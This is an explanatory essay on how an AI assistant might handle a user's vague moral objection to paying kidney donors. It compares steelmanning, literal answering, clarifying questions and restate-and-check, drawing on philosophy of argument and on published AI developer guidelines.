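# Restating a User's Vague Moral Objection Before Answering It

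## The question and a worked example

A vague moral claim is a statement that something is wrong that doesn't specify the reason, scope or strength of the objection. Users of AI assistants often make such claims. For example, a user might open a conversation with "It's just not right to pay people for their kidneys," without giving a reason or asking a question. The assistant can work out the strongest objection to kidney sales and answer that, answer the sentence as written, or check with the user before going further.

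The disagreement over which it should do is partly ethical, since it concerns who gets to say what a person's objection is. It is also partly factual, since it depends on how well a language model can recover what somebody meant and how hearing one's own view restated affects that view. Payment for kidneys is a good test case because thoughtful people oppose it for largely unrelated reasons. Nearly every country bans the trade (Iran is the usually cited exception), so the user's opinion is a common one.

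### What the user might mean

The user's reason for objecting may be the treatment of sellers. People who sell a kidney would mostly be short of money, and a buyer who takes advantage of that exploits them. Even this reason is ambiguous in a way that affects the remedy. Raising the price would help if the wrong is that sellers are paid too little, but it would make the problem worse if the wrong is that poor people feel pressure to accept surgery they would otherwise refuse.

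Or the user may think that body parts should not be for sale at all, though donating a kidney is fine. This objection holds even when the seller is well off and gets a good price, so no change to the terms of sale would answer it.

A user thinking about patients has another complaint, that rich patients would outbid poor ones for kidneys and leave them waiting. This objection depends on who buys the kidneys, and it loses most of its force if a public agency buys them all and allocates them by medical need.

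The user may also have only an intuition that putting a price on a kidney is wrong, with no worked-out reason behind it. The word "just" in their sentence is weak evidence for this, because people say "it's just wrong" when they have run out of reasons, though they also say it for emphasis. The intuition could still be right, since most people are sure that cruelty is wrong long before they can give a theory of why.

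The differences matter as soon as the assistant offers a counterargument, because defenders of payment commonly propose protections for sellers or public purchase, and each proposal addresses only some of the objections.

| What the user has in mind | High pay, a waiting period and lifelong care for sellers | Public purchase, with kidneys going to patients by medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers exploit poor sellers | Answers much of it, unless need itself spoils consent | Does little, since the sellers would still be poor |
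| Body parts should not be for sale | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| Kidneys would go to the rich | Changes nothing, and high prices may make it worse | Answers most of it |
| An intuition with no worked-out ground | Unknown, perhaps to the user as well | Unknown, perhaps to the user as well |

Besides the ground, the user has not specified the claim's scope, its strength, or whether it concerns morality or law. The claim might cover cash from a patient but not a tax credit from the state, or living sellers but not a payment toward a dead donor's funeral. Payment might be wrong whatever the consequences, or wrong unless it would save a great many lives. Many people think adultery is wrong but don't want it to be illegal, and someone could take the same view of selling a kidney. With four possible grounds and only two options for each of the other three gaps, the sentence has at least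 32 readings. They are not equally likely, and a user can hold two grounds at once, but an assistant that replies as if there were one obvious meaning is making several guesses at once.

### Four replies and a silent variant

A steelman is the strongest version of a position, including repairs its holder did not make. An assistant whose policy is to steelman the claim and answer the result might write:

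> The strongest form of your objection is that someone who sells a kidney to clear a debt consents only because every other option looks worse, and that a decent society would deal with the debt instead of taking the kidney. I think that objection is serious, and it counts most against a cheap, unregulated trade. A scheme with a high fixed payment, a three-month waiting period and lifelong medical care would address much of it, whereas a ban would leave the person still in debt.

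The opening sentences of that reply restate the user's claim in the assistant's own words. The assistant introduced the debt, the point about consent and the decent society.

If the assistant instead answers the claim as stated, it supplies no ground on the user's behalf:

> I'm not convinced that it's always wrong. Patients die waiting for a kidney, and payment would probably lead more people to donate. We also let people risk their bodies for pay in jobs such as deep-sea fishing. You may have a reason that outweighs these points.

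A clarifying question asks the user to supply what the claim leaves out. It can be very short:

> What seems wrong about it to you?

The assistant could add options to its question, such as the seller's situation, the idea of selling a body part, or who gets the kidney. Options make the question easier to answer, but they also suggest grounds to a user who may not have had any, so offering them is already partway to restating the objection.

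To restate and check is to offer a restatement as a guess and invite the user to correct it:

> I'm guessing you're worried that most of the sellers would be poor and would agree because they needed the money. Is that it, or does something else about the idea bother you? If I've guessed right, a lot depends on the terms, and we could look at what a fair scheme would have to include.

Defenders of steelmanning say it gives the user's side its best hearing. Others prefer to answer the words as given because that leaves the user in control of the claim, or to ask for clarification because the user knows what they meant.

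The steelman policy also has a silent variant. Here the assistant repairs the claim exactly as before but leaves the restatement out, so that only the answer reaches the screen:

> A well-run scheme could pay a high fixed price, make every seller wait three months and cover their medical care for life. Even desperate sellers would have time to decide, and nobody would be cheated.

A user who thinks that kidneys should not be for sale has just read a reply to an objection they do not hold, and the reply contains no restatement for them to correct. They may decide that the assistant missed the point or, worse, that it dealt with their objection. Substitution means attributing to the user a claim or ground they do not hold. An assistant that steelmans aloud risks substitution, but the user can see the restatement and say "that isn't what I meant." If it steelmans silently, the risk is the same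 and the user is much less likely to catch the mistake.

### Choosing a meaning and repairing an argument

Reading someone charitably is different from steelmanning them, though people often use the terms interchangeably. To read someone charitably is to choose the most reasonable meaning their words plausibly allow, whereas a steelman can go beyond what the words allow. The opposite fault is the straw man, a version of a position that is weaker than the one its holder has, and so easier to refute. An assistant that told the kidney user not to be squeamish about surgery would be answering a straw man, because it would be treating a moral objection as a fear of surgery.

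Suppose the user adds, "Poor people will be forced into it." "Forced" might mean that somebody threatens them, or that need leaves them little choice. A charitable reader picks the second meaning because ordinary English permits it and it is the more reasonable thing to believe about a legal market. At this point the assistant has chosen between meanings but has not yet repaired the objection.

The argument is now that paying poor people for their kidneys is wrong because need would pressure them into selling. But need also pressures people into mining and night shifts, and the user presumably does not think it wrong to pay miners. A helpful assistant can strengthen the argument by adding a premise, for instance that a miner can quit but a seller cannot get the kidney back. However, the user did not offer that premise and may not believe it. A user who objects to the way mines treat poor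 workers would instead have accepted that the argument applies to mining too.

Interpretation and repair require different evidence. The user can confirm or deny having meant "pressed by need". Whether the premise about permanence improves the argument depends on the argument itself, and the user has no special authority on that question. An assistant can therefore repair the argument successfully and still completely misinterpret the user.

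The bare kidney sentence is even harder, because the user has given no argument to repair. An assistant that brings up exploitation has understood the user correctly if they were thinking of poor sellers, but has invented a reason for them if they had only an intuition. The reply is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from reading it which one happened.

Choosing the strongest ground for an objection also makes an assistant more likely to misidentify the user's view whenever that ground is not also the most likely one. In an invented example, an assistant puts the chance that the user thinks body parts should not be for sale at 45 percent, exploitation at 30, unfair access at 10, and no worked-out ground at 15. It also judges exploitation the strongest argument. If it names the most likely ground, that body parts should not be for sale, it is wrong about the user 55 percent of the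 time, compared with 70 percent if it names exploitation. Charitable readers run some of the same risk, since the most reasonable meaning may not be the most probable one, but they at least stay within what the user's words allow.

One way to tell whether a restatement is faithful is to let the people who hold the view judge it. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test, modeled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. To pass, someone must state a view so that its holders accept the statement as their own. A steelman can fail this test even when a weaker argument would pass because it is the one people actually have. For example, an economist might recast "body parts should not be for sale" as the claim that payment drives away unpaid donors and so causes deaths. Other economists may find that version stronger because it rests on a prediction they can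 check, but many people who hold the original view would not recognize it, since they would object to sales even if the supply of kidneys doubled.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for AI systems based on a similar idea. An answer about a controversial topic should be one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. An account of kidney sales that 80 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents thought fair would fall short, while one that 60 percent of each group thought fair would meet the requirement of equal approval. Stray doesn't settle for accuracy alone because people can deceive using only true facts. The silent reply about waiting periods is an example, since every sentence in it could be true. However, a group's approval is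 evidence about the group, and a statement of the case against kidney sales that nearly all opponents accept can still misrepresent the particular user's objection.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Two large developers publish the rules they want their models to follow, and both have written about interpretation. Anthropic published its current rules on January 21, 2026, and uses them in training its assistant, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) tells Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want. For example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, so offering only one is too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content, so substantive edits are too liberal.

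The essay is the closer parallel to the kidney sentence, because a steelman substantively changes somebody's opinion, and this user did not ask even for better flow. But Askell and colleagues write that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, and they want Claude to attend to a person's deeper goals as well as the immediate request. A user who wants to understand their own discomfort might get more from a good statement of the exploitation argument than from being taken at their word. Anthropic also treats moral intuitions as data, so an objection without worked-out grounds still deserves weight, and Claude need not invent a theory for it first.

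"Most plausible" is a different standard from "most charitable" or "strongest." Taken at face value, it favors the 45 percent reading in the invented figures above. It helps less when two or three readings are about equally plausible, as is usual with vague moral claims.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company has revised several times. The October 2025 edition tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. The Model Spec also tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. For the kidney user, the inconvenience is one extra message, but the harm of a wrong assumption is harder to estimate because nothing gets deleted.

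The Model Spec also calls for the strongest arguments on each side of a contested question. An assistant can present these arguments without attributing them to the user, so the instruction doesn't require it to steelman the user's objection. For example, "Opponents of kidney sales argue that a seller's financial need undermines consent" reports a position in the debate. "Your objection is that a seller's financial need undermines consent" gives the same argument but also claims that the user holds it, which may replace the user's actual objection with a different one.

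According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified on August 18, 2026 how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when an assistant restates a vague objection, because the reason it supplies often depends on factual premises. Someone who fears that kidneys would go to the rich, for example, is assuming a market in which patients bid. If the assistant attributes this fear to the user and then corrects the assumption, it may be correcting an error the user never made.

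The current edition dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the update was made because models now need to understand people's intentions and values, beyond the specific instructions they receive. A new subsection covers how the model should use context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), earlier conversations and stored memories should inform how the model interprets a person's intentions. If the kidney user had spent the previous week asking about predatory lenders, exploitation would become a better guess, but the model could still be wrong.

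Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes at length the passage closest to the present question. In it, OpenAI warns against excessive literalness, and also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants," because such a model substitutes its own judgment for the person's. The model may consider how a user would respond to new information or time for thought, and may raise such considerations with them, but it may not treat its forecast of where the user will end up as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. The reasoning applies fairly well to moral claims. A steelman is often a forecast of what the user would say after an hour's reflection, and an assistant could offer it as something to consider without reporting it as what the user said. On that reading, the silent variant is the hardest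 of the replies to defend.

According to Mowshowitz, the new edition also has the model address every plausible reading of an ambiguous question where it can. For the kidney sentence, the model would give one response in case the worry is about sellers and another in case it is about selling body parts at all. This avoids attributing any single ground to the user, but the reply is long and has the same side effect as a menu of options. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so help little with difficult cases, and a vague moral objection is a difficult case.

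Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when asked, should otherwise approach questions objectively, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The kidney user has not asked for anything. Whether stating a moral view to an assistant invites it to argue back is a matter of interpretation, and that question comes before any question about grounds.

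Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. The misunderstandings in their examples are also easier to notice than the one considered here. Someone who wanted a tidy desktop and finds it empty knows at once that the assistant misunderstood. When an assistant misreads a moral objection, only the user can notice, and they can do so reliably only if the assistant has written down how it interpreted the objection.

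## The case for restating the claim in its strongest form

Some arguments for steelmanning are reasons for an assistant to work out the strongest version of an objection before replying, while others are reasons to show that version to the user. If a user objected to kidney sales, an assistant that accepted only the first kind of argument would look hard for the best case against them, but might never restate the objection to the user.

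### Testing the claim against its best reason

The classic argument from truth comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that the truth on moral and political questions depends on a balance between conflicting reasons, so people who don't know the other side's reasons have no ground for preferring their own opinion. They need to know those reasons "in their most plausible and persuasive form." Where no real opponents exist, Mill told people to imagine them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent.

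The argument for an assistant restating a claim in its strongest form has two premises: a claim can have better reasons than its speaker gives, and anyone judging the claim should judge it by the best of those reasons. If both premises hold, refuting a badly worded version of a claim shows very little about whether the claim is true. For example, someone may oppose a legal kidney market because they fear it would harm poor people who refuse to sell. They can accept that patients die waiting for kidneys and that divers risk their bodies for pay, and still oppose the market.

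Zack Davis, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), a reply to Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), defends steelmanning as an ordinary part of looking for the truth. When someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, Davis wants to fix the flaw and answer the improved version, because it may expose a real weakness, while rebutting the original would teach nothing. Programmers do the same thing constantly when they accept a colleague's suggested code change with some edits of their own, and nobody has a special name for it.

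Davis admits that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes build a worse argument than the one they started with. The remedy then is the Ideological Turing Test, and someone who expects to fail it badly should say "I don't get it" and leave the argument alone. Davis also expects a steelman to start from what the other person wrote. One commenter replied that people often leave out the reason that seems most obvious to them, so a reader who repairs only the stated reasons may strengthen the wrong ones. This worry is greatest with the kidney user, who gave no reasons at all.

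The argument from truth is strong for an assistant deciding what to think, but it gives no reason to attribute the strengthened objection to the user, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who holds it. The assistant learns as much by testing the argument privately, or by presenting it as something opponents of kidney sales believe. In *A New Approach to Charity*, the philosopher Trudy Govier raises a related worry about treating a person's argument as merely a starting point for finding out which premises are true. Davis's model involves two people who care mainly about the subject and don't mind what happens to their wording, and the user who objects to kidney sales may not be like that.

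Mill does give a reason to show the user the strengthened objection, though. He wrote that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory if the objectors have no opportunity to show that it isn't. His example was the Catholic Church of his day, whose clergy could read heretical books in order to answer them, while the laity needed special permission. An assistant that strengthens an objection silently and shows only its answer puts the user in the laity's position. Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, since a teacher's secondhand version lacks their force. By that standard, an assistant would do well to point the user to an essay by someone who holds the objection, as well as writing its own summary.

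### Socrates speaks for Protagoras

Plato's *Theaetetus* contains an early steelman, along with early doubts about it. Protagoras taught that man is the measure of all things, meaning that whatever appears to a person is so for that person. Socrates and Theaetetus treat this as the view that knowledge is perception, and quickly reject it. Someone who looks at a thing and then shuts their eyes still remembers it but no longer perceives it, so if knowledge were perception, they would remember the thing without knowing it, which is absurd.

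Socrates is not satisfied with his victory over Protagoras, who is dead and cannot defend his doctrine, which Socrates calls an orphan. So Socrates makes a speech on his behalf (166a–168c). Speaking as Protagoras, he complains that Socrates frightened a boy into a bad answer, and says the boy's defeat counts against Protagoras only if the boy answered as Protagoras would have. Socrates then repairs the doctrine. Food tastes bitter to a sick man, and he isn't mistaken about that. A doctor can't give him a truer taste but can change his condition so that the food tastes good, and a wise teacher does the same for opinions. This version explains how Protagoras could teach anything if nobody's perceptions are false.

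Socrates soon asks whether Protagoras would have accepted the speech made on his behalf. The speech conceded that some people are wiser than others about what is better and worse, and Socrates notes that someone might deny that he and his companions had the authority to concede this for Protagoras. He therefore goes back to Protagoras's own statement and argues from that. Later he imagines Protagoras sticking his head out of the ground, convicting him of talking nonsense, and running off. Socrates also tells Theodorus, a friend of Protagoras, not to expect him to defend the dead man "by any and every means" while Theodorus does nothing.

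The speech improved the discussion because the easy refutation had missed what was interesting in Protagoras's doctrine. But the speech could not establish what Protagoras himself thought. Because Protagoras was dead, Socrates could only check the speech with one of Protagoras's friends, whereas the assistant can ask the kidney user directly whether it has represented their view correctly.

### The objection to kidney sales, step by step

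The obvious way to strengthen the kidney objection, through the seller who agrees only out of desperation, runs into the reply that a ban leaves that seller in debt. A stronger objection concerns poor people who do not want to sell. The philosopher Simon Rippon argued along these lines in *Imposing Options on People in Poverty* (2014). With the gaps filled in, the argument could run as follows:

1. The payment in question is cash, and it goes to living people under a lawful scheme. (Added. The user set no scope.)
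2. Most of the people who sold would be poor or in debt. (Added, factual.)
3. Once a kidney has a lawful price, lenders, relatives and officials can treat it as money that its owner has chosen not to raise. (Added, factual.)
4. Poor people who would rather keep both kidneys would therefore face a new pressure to sell, and some would lose loans or help if they refused. (Added, an inference.)
5. Better terms would not remove the pressure. A higher price makes an unsold kidney worth more, and neither a waiting period nor lifelong care helps someone who never wanted the operation. (Added, factual.)
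6. Nobody should have to justify keeping a part of their own body, and it is wrong to put that burden on poor people in order to give others the choice of selling. (Added, moral.)
7. The benefit to patients does not outweigh this wrong while governments have other ways to obtain kidneys, such as covering donors' expenses and arranging exchanges between incompatible pairs. (Added, moral and factual.)
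8. So it's not right to pay people for their kidneys. (The user's claim.)

The user supplied the last line and the assistant supplied the other seven. Still, the exercise showed that neither protections for sellers nor public purchase would relieve the pressure on unwilling people. An assistant that considered only the desperate seller would have wrongly believed it had answered the best case against payment.

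Some evidence supports the factual premises. Goyal and colleagues surveyed 305 people who had sold a kidney in Chennai, India, and reported in 2002 that 96 percent had sold to pay off debts and that about three quarters were still in debt. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen, who worked in the same region in the 1990s, described moneylenders who treated a borrower's kidney as a kind of collateral. Both studied a poorly paid trade with little protection for sellers, so their findings are weaker evidence about a well-run public scheme, where the law could forbid lenders to ask borrowers to sell a kidney. A defender of payment would probably put more effort into disputing the moral premises, arguing that a patient who dies waiting for a kidney has lost more than a person who has to refuse a lender.

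The argument also fails if a scheme buys kidneys only from people with above-average incomes. Some users would then drop their objection, and for them the restatement was probably close to what they meant. A user who thinks that body parts should not be for sale would still object, and the assistant would have argued for a view other than theirs.

### What people owe each other in an argument

The argument from respect concerns how to treat someone who disagrees. In 1960 Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and game theorist, proposed principles for ethical debate, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett later turned into four rules. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) quotes them from Dennett's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. The critic first re-expresses the other person's position so clearly and fairly that the person says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting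 it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything learned from the other person. The critic may criticize only after taking these steps.

Dennett's first rule is to restate a position so well that the person who holds it gives thanks and says, "I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Following it means showing the user the restatement. The rule also sets a higher standard than steelmanning, because the user has to find the restatement better than their own wording and still recognize the position as theirs.

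Rapoport's version included stating the conditions under which the other side is right. For example, an assistant could say that the objection to kidney sales holds wherever lenders can find out who has not sold a kidney. This is useful even if the user was not thinking of lenders.

Dennett's rules are also good tactics because, as The Marginalian notes, a critic who follows them gets a more receptive audience. But a receptive audience is worth having only if the criticism is sound, and the rules would work equally well for someone making a bad argument. If an assistant owes users a restatement, there must be a better reason than winning a receptive audience.

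In *Charity for Moral Reasons?* (2021), the philosopher Katharina Stevens starts from the idea that respecting people includes treating them as equals in having reasons and acting on them. Anyone who argues with another person at least pretends to weigh that person's reasons along with their own. If they don't make the effort needed to find out what those reasons are, they are only pretending, which humiliates the other person, who was arguing in earnest. Since people have the same dignity whether or not they speak well, a listener owes an inarticulate speaker more effort. Stevens therefore rejects the view that a sloppy argument deserves little charity, except when a capable speaker is being lazy or a troll is being sloppy on purpose.

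Stevens adds an argument from harm for readers who do not share this idea of dignity. People feel like valued members of a community when others try to understand their reasons, and they take it badly when the effort turns out to be pretended. Stevens compares a fake hearing to letting someone raise a hand in a vote and then not counting it.

According to Stevens, asking the person what they meant may not work, because they may be unable to put the objection any better or may still be working out their reasons. A listener who jumps to one reading also never notices that there is anything to ask about. An assistant that took the kidney sentence for squeamishness about surgery, for example, would see no need for a question.

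Stevens was writing about arguments between people. The point about pretense applies fairly well to an assistant, since a reply that addresses only the easiest version of an objection gives the user the false impression that their objection was considered. It is less certain that the point about harm applies. When a colleague ignores someone's reasons, the person learns something about their standing among other people, and it isn't clear that they learn anything similar from a careless reply by software.

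Stevens also defends a weaker duty than full steelmanning, which is to look for the reasons the speaker is trying to give, as the speaker sees them. Stevens rejects "strong" charity, which picks whatever argument the interpreter finds most convincing, because it can replace the speaker's reason with the interpreter's and be as humiliating as no charity at all. The listener should usually offer possible readings and invite corrections rather than interpret in private. The argument from respect therefore supports restating the objection aloud, but only if the restatement is faithful. Some people may object even to that. *Please Keep Your Charity out of My Agency* argues that charitable interpretation can be paternalistic and that listeners should by default take what people say at face value.

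In a later paper, *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (2025), Stevens tries to keep what is good in the steelman. Charity on the interpreter's terms distorts the argument, but charity only on the speaker's terms also goes wrong, because the interpreter studies the speaker without asking whether the speaker might be right. Stevens recommends doing both in sequence and calls this complex charity. Suppose the kidney user thinks that people may give away parts of their bodies but not sell them. An assistant would first try to understand this view from the inside, then look for a link to something it already accepts, such as the rule that citizens may cast their votes but not sell them. If the link holds, the assistant has found a reason that might change its own view and that the user would still recognize; if not, it has found a real objection to the user's position.

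### When one side argues much better than the other

A fluent assistant can produce a plausible reply to almost any clumsy objection, sound or not, so losing the argument is weak evidence that the user was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant leaves users with nothing to say 95 percent of the time when their objection is mistaken and 90 percent of the time when it is sound. A user who started at even odds should, after losing, put the chance that the objection was mistaken at about 51 percent. Losing is stronger evidence if the assistant has to answer the best version of each objection. If it can do so for 80 percent of the mistaken objections and 30 percent of the sound ones, a loss raises the chance to about 73 percent.

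Mill observed that beliefs held without grounds tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument." Such a belief may still be true. A user who is right about kidney sales but can't say why could easily give up the belief after reading one confident paragraph about transplant waiting lists.

The moral premise is that a party with a large advantage in skill should help the other side state its case. Stevens supports this with an account of when it is acceptable to argue to win. A contest between arguers can sort good reasons from bad ones if they are roughly matched in skill and in how clearly they understand their own reasons, but if they are badly mismatched, it measures wit instead. Stevens describes an alternative in which arguers pause whenever one of them is struggling, work out together what that person is trying to say, and then go back to arguing.

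According to Stevens, the argumentation theorist Marcin Lewiński objects that charity makes arguers work against their own goal of winning and take on responsibility for their opponent's case. That is a fair objection for a human debater, but an assistant has no side to protect in a conversation about kidneys and can write out the opposing case with very little effort.

On this argument, the assistant must state the premises it has found, because the user can't defend a position with premises they haven't seen, but it need not claim that the user held them all along. The assistant is still the more skilled arguer when it is helping, so a user who can't rebut a fluent argument may also find it hard to reject a fluent account of their own opinion. The users who most need help are therefore most at risk of having their view replaced by the assistant's. Stevens warns that an interpreter in a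 stronger social position can accidentally flatten other people's reasoning.

### Objections that people lack the words for

Sometimes people can't state an objection because they lack the concept for it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term hermeneutical injustice for cases where people can't make sense of an important part of their experience because society lacks the shared concepts, and society lacks them because people like them have had too little say in forming such concepts. Fricker's central example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she wrote that she had left for personal reasons, and the office denied her claim. She later met other women with similar stories, and in 1975 the group settled on the phrase "sexual harassment."

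The benefits form was, in effect, a clarifying question, and it failed because Wood had no term for the answer. This is good evidence that asking isn't always enough and that people can have a serious complaint they cannot name. The example gives less support to an assistant supplying the name itself, because the women found the phrase by comparing their own experiences and could tell that it fitted. The kidney case is also only partly similar. Words such as "exploitation" and "commodification" already exist, and a user who doesn't know them lacks vocabulary, which need not be an injustice. Still, hearing a few possible terms could help such a user, so the argument supports offering them as suggestions.

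Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, made a bolder claim in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He accepted that revulsion is not an argument, but held that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words through reasoning. One of his examples is incest between a father and his adult daughter, which horrifies nearly everyone even if both consent, though few can fully explain why. If Kass is right, a person's failure to give a reason is weak evidence that none exists, and an assistant should look for one before dismissing the reaction. Anthropic's instruction to treat moral intuitions as data reflects a milder version of this idea. Psychologists have also run experiments on people who keep a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it, and the results bear on whether the assistant would find a reason the person already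 had.

In an earlier essay, *Organs for Sale?* (1992), Kass tried to explain the repugnance many people feel toward organ sales. He also admitted that he would probably spare no expense to get a kidney for his own child. A person can evidently feel the objection strongly and still expect to act against it, which is one more reason not to guess how strong the kidney user's claim is.

The obvious objection to Kass is that repugnance has supported a great deal of prejudice. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, and many of the rest would have confidently called such a marriage disgusting. An assistant that builds the best argument it can for every feeling of disgust will sometimes give a prejudice a respectable argument it didn't have before.

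Defenders of steelmanning can reply that people find out whether a good argument supports a feeling by stating the argument. People who wanted to keep the bans on interracial marriage often said that the children would suffer. That argument depends on other people treating the children badly, so it gives a reason to blame those people rather than the parents. The objection to kidney sales holds up better when written out, because the pressure on unwilling sellers doesn't depend on anyone sharing the user's disgust. A failed search for a good argument can also damage a position. Itamar, in *Rapoport's Rules*, quotes Dennett's remark that a heroic attempt to find a defensible reading of a position can be more devastating than a hatchet job if it finds nothing.

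The reply works only if the assistant is willing to tell the user when the best argument it could find for the objection was weak. A model that can write a persuasive paragraph for any conclusion will rarely fail to find an argument, so it has to be better at judging arguments than at producing them. Even then, Kass would not be fully satisfied, because he thought a feeling could be right even if the search for an argument failed. His position supports giving the user's reaction some weight in the assistant's own thinking, but it gives little support to telling the user what the reaction amounts to, because any argument the assistant states will leave out the part that Kass thought nobody could put into words.

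## The case for answering the claim as the user made it

Suppose the user who says it's just not right to pay people for their kidneys thinks that body parts should not be for sale. The assistant decides that exploitation is the best ground for the objection, and replies:

> The real worry is that poor people would sell cheaply because they're desperate. But that's a problem with the price. If a public agency paid every seller $100,000 and covered their medical care for life, nobody would be taking advantage of them.

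This may be a good answer to someone who worries about poor sellers, but it doesn't answer this user. A large payment may even seem worse to them than a small one, since it is more money for something they think should not have a price.

### Refuting the wrong argument

The user and the assistant are discussing different arguments for the same conclusion, that payment is wrong. Refuting one argument doesn't refute the conclusion, or arguments for it that rest on other premises. The user's objection therefore remains unanswered, although the assistant appears to have answered it.

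If the best argument for a claim fails, weaker arguments that share no premises with it can still succeed, just as a jury that acquits someone of the charge with the best evidence still has to decide the other charges. Defenders of steelmanning tend to assume that the weaker arguments fail too. They are right when a weaker argument is a poorer statement of the same reasoning, such as an accusation of exploitation that cites a worse study.

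Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. A bystander gives the objection about selling body parts a 60 percent chance of being sound and the objection about exploitation a 50 percent chance, treats them as independent, and thinks either would make payment wrong. The bystander should then see an 80 percent chance that at least one is sound. If the assistant's reply cuts the exploitation objection to 10 percent, that figure should fall to 64 percent. A user who relied only on the objection about body parts should stay at 60 percent. If they drop to 10 percent because the reply sounded like an answer to their objection, they have changed their mind for no reason.

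Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, draws attention to straw men that fool the people whose arguments they distort. Writers on the straw man have often assumed that it fools onlookers, since the person whose argument is distorted would notice. Users who have never put the reason for their objection into words are presumably the easiest to fool, because they have nothing definite to compare the reply with.

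A defender of steelmanning can fairly say that the assistant in this example chose badly. A better one would have noticed that a higher price doesn't address the concern of people who object to the sale itself, and would have answered them too. But an assistant that answers every ground it can think of is no longer answering the strongest version of the claim, and it may still miss the user's ground.

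### A critic's idea of the best argument

On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, critics have called steelmanning an insidious form of strawmanning. They argue that informed people soon hear all the common arguments on a subject, so if they still disagree, there is usually a special reason. One side's real argument may be something people avoid saying in company, or the two sides may see the world so differently that neither can follow the other without a long explanation.

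When the user's real argument is unwelcome, the steelmanner keeps the conclusion but replaces the reason with a more acceptable one. Suppose the kidney user believes that the body belongs to God and that nobody may sell what isn't theirs. An assistant that avoids theology might restate this as a worry that an organ trade would erode respect for the human body. The new argument is easier to discuss with strangers, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A risk of eroding respect is a reason to run a small trial first, whereas the user's argument rules out even a trial.

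When the other person's reasoning is unfamiliar, the steelmanner can't reconstruct it and substitutes the best argument they already know. But they have already considered that argument and found it unconvincing, so their attempt at charity attributes to the other person a case they will reject. Politeness then makes the mistake harder to correct. A steelmanner who bluntly called the original argument stupid would hear the other person defend it, and might be embarrassed into taking it seriously. A polite one offers a stronger version and, when the other person turns it down, concludes that they prefer a worse argument. Asking the other person to approve the restatement may or may not prevent this.

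In Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, the economics blogger Noah Smith explains why he declined a Washington Post editor's request for a series of articles making the strongest case for Donald Trump's economic proposals. He thinks a critic is an unreliable guide to the best version of an idea. He opposes mass deportation, for example, and the best honest case he could make for it would be either feeble or beside the point. He might say that law and order must come first even though the policy achieves little, or that deportations would make room for more legal immigration, which most supporters of deportation don't want. Those supporters would suspect him of making their case badly on purpose.

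People often know an argument without having thought it through, and writing out the other side's case is one way to discover that they haven't. A reader commenting on Econlib, an economics website, therefore went too far in concluding that nobody can steelman well enough to change their own mind, because anyone who could would have changed it already. Another reader pointed out that the people someone happens to meet may not have made the best argument for their own position.

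A language model also relies less than Smith does on inventing the other side's case, because it can draw directly on the many arguments against organ sales in its training text. This helps with positions that good writers have defended, but less with one user's private reason, which may not appear in any essay.

### Describing a view before improving it

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger recommends aiming for an accurate description instead of a charitable one. What somebody believes is a factual question, and Bensinger thinks charity tempts people to treat it as a game in which every player should get a fair share of points. The word "charity" also conflates being friendly with having accurate beliefs about others, though you can do one without the other. Assuming that the kidney user has a subtle theory of why organs can't be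 property would be friendly, but the assumption is false if they don't have one.

Bensinger would rather have people try to pass a version of each other's Ideological Turing Test. To pass, someone only has to describe another person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, without matching their jargon or manner of speaking. He also wants people to look for cruxes, the points that would change one side's mind if settled. In the debate over selling kidneys, a crux might be whether payment would still be wrong if every seller were rich.

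Steelmanning has a small place in this scheme as a way to think of new arguments, as long as the person doing it announces a change of subject. Bensinger quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says one can do this politely by rejecting somebody's reason, accepting their conclusion because of a different argument, and asking whether that is good enough to move on. But one has to be ready to hear that the original reason matters for what comes next. If the assistant grants that kidney sales are wrong because they put pressure on the poor, and the user then objects to wealthy students selling blood plasma, it becomes clear that the two agreed about kidney sales for different reasons. Bensinger also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who finds that steelman versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views.

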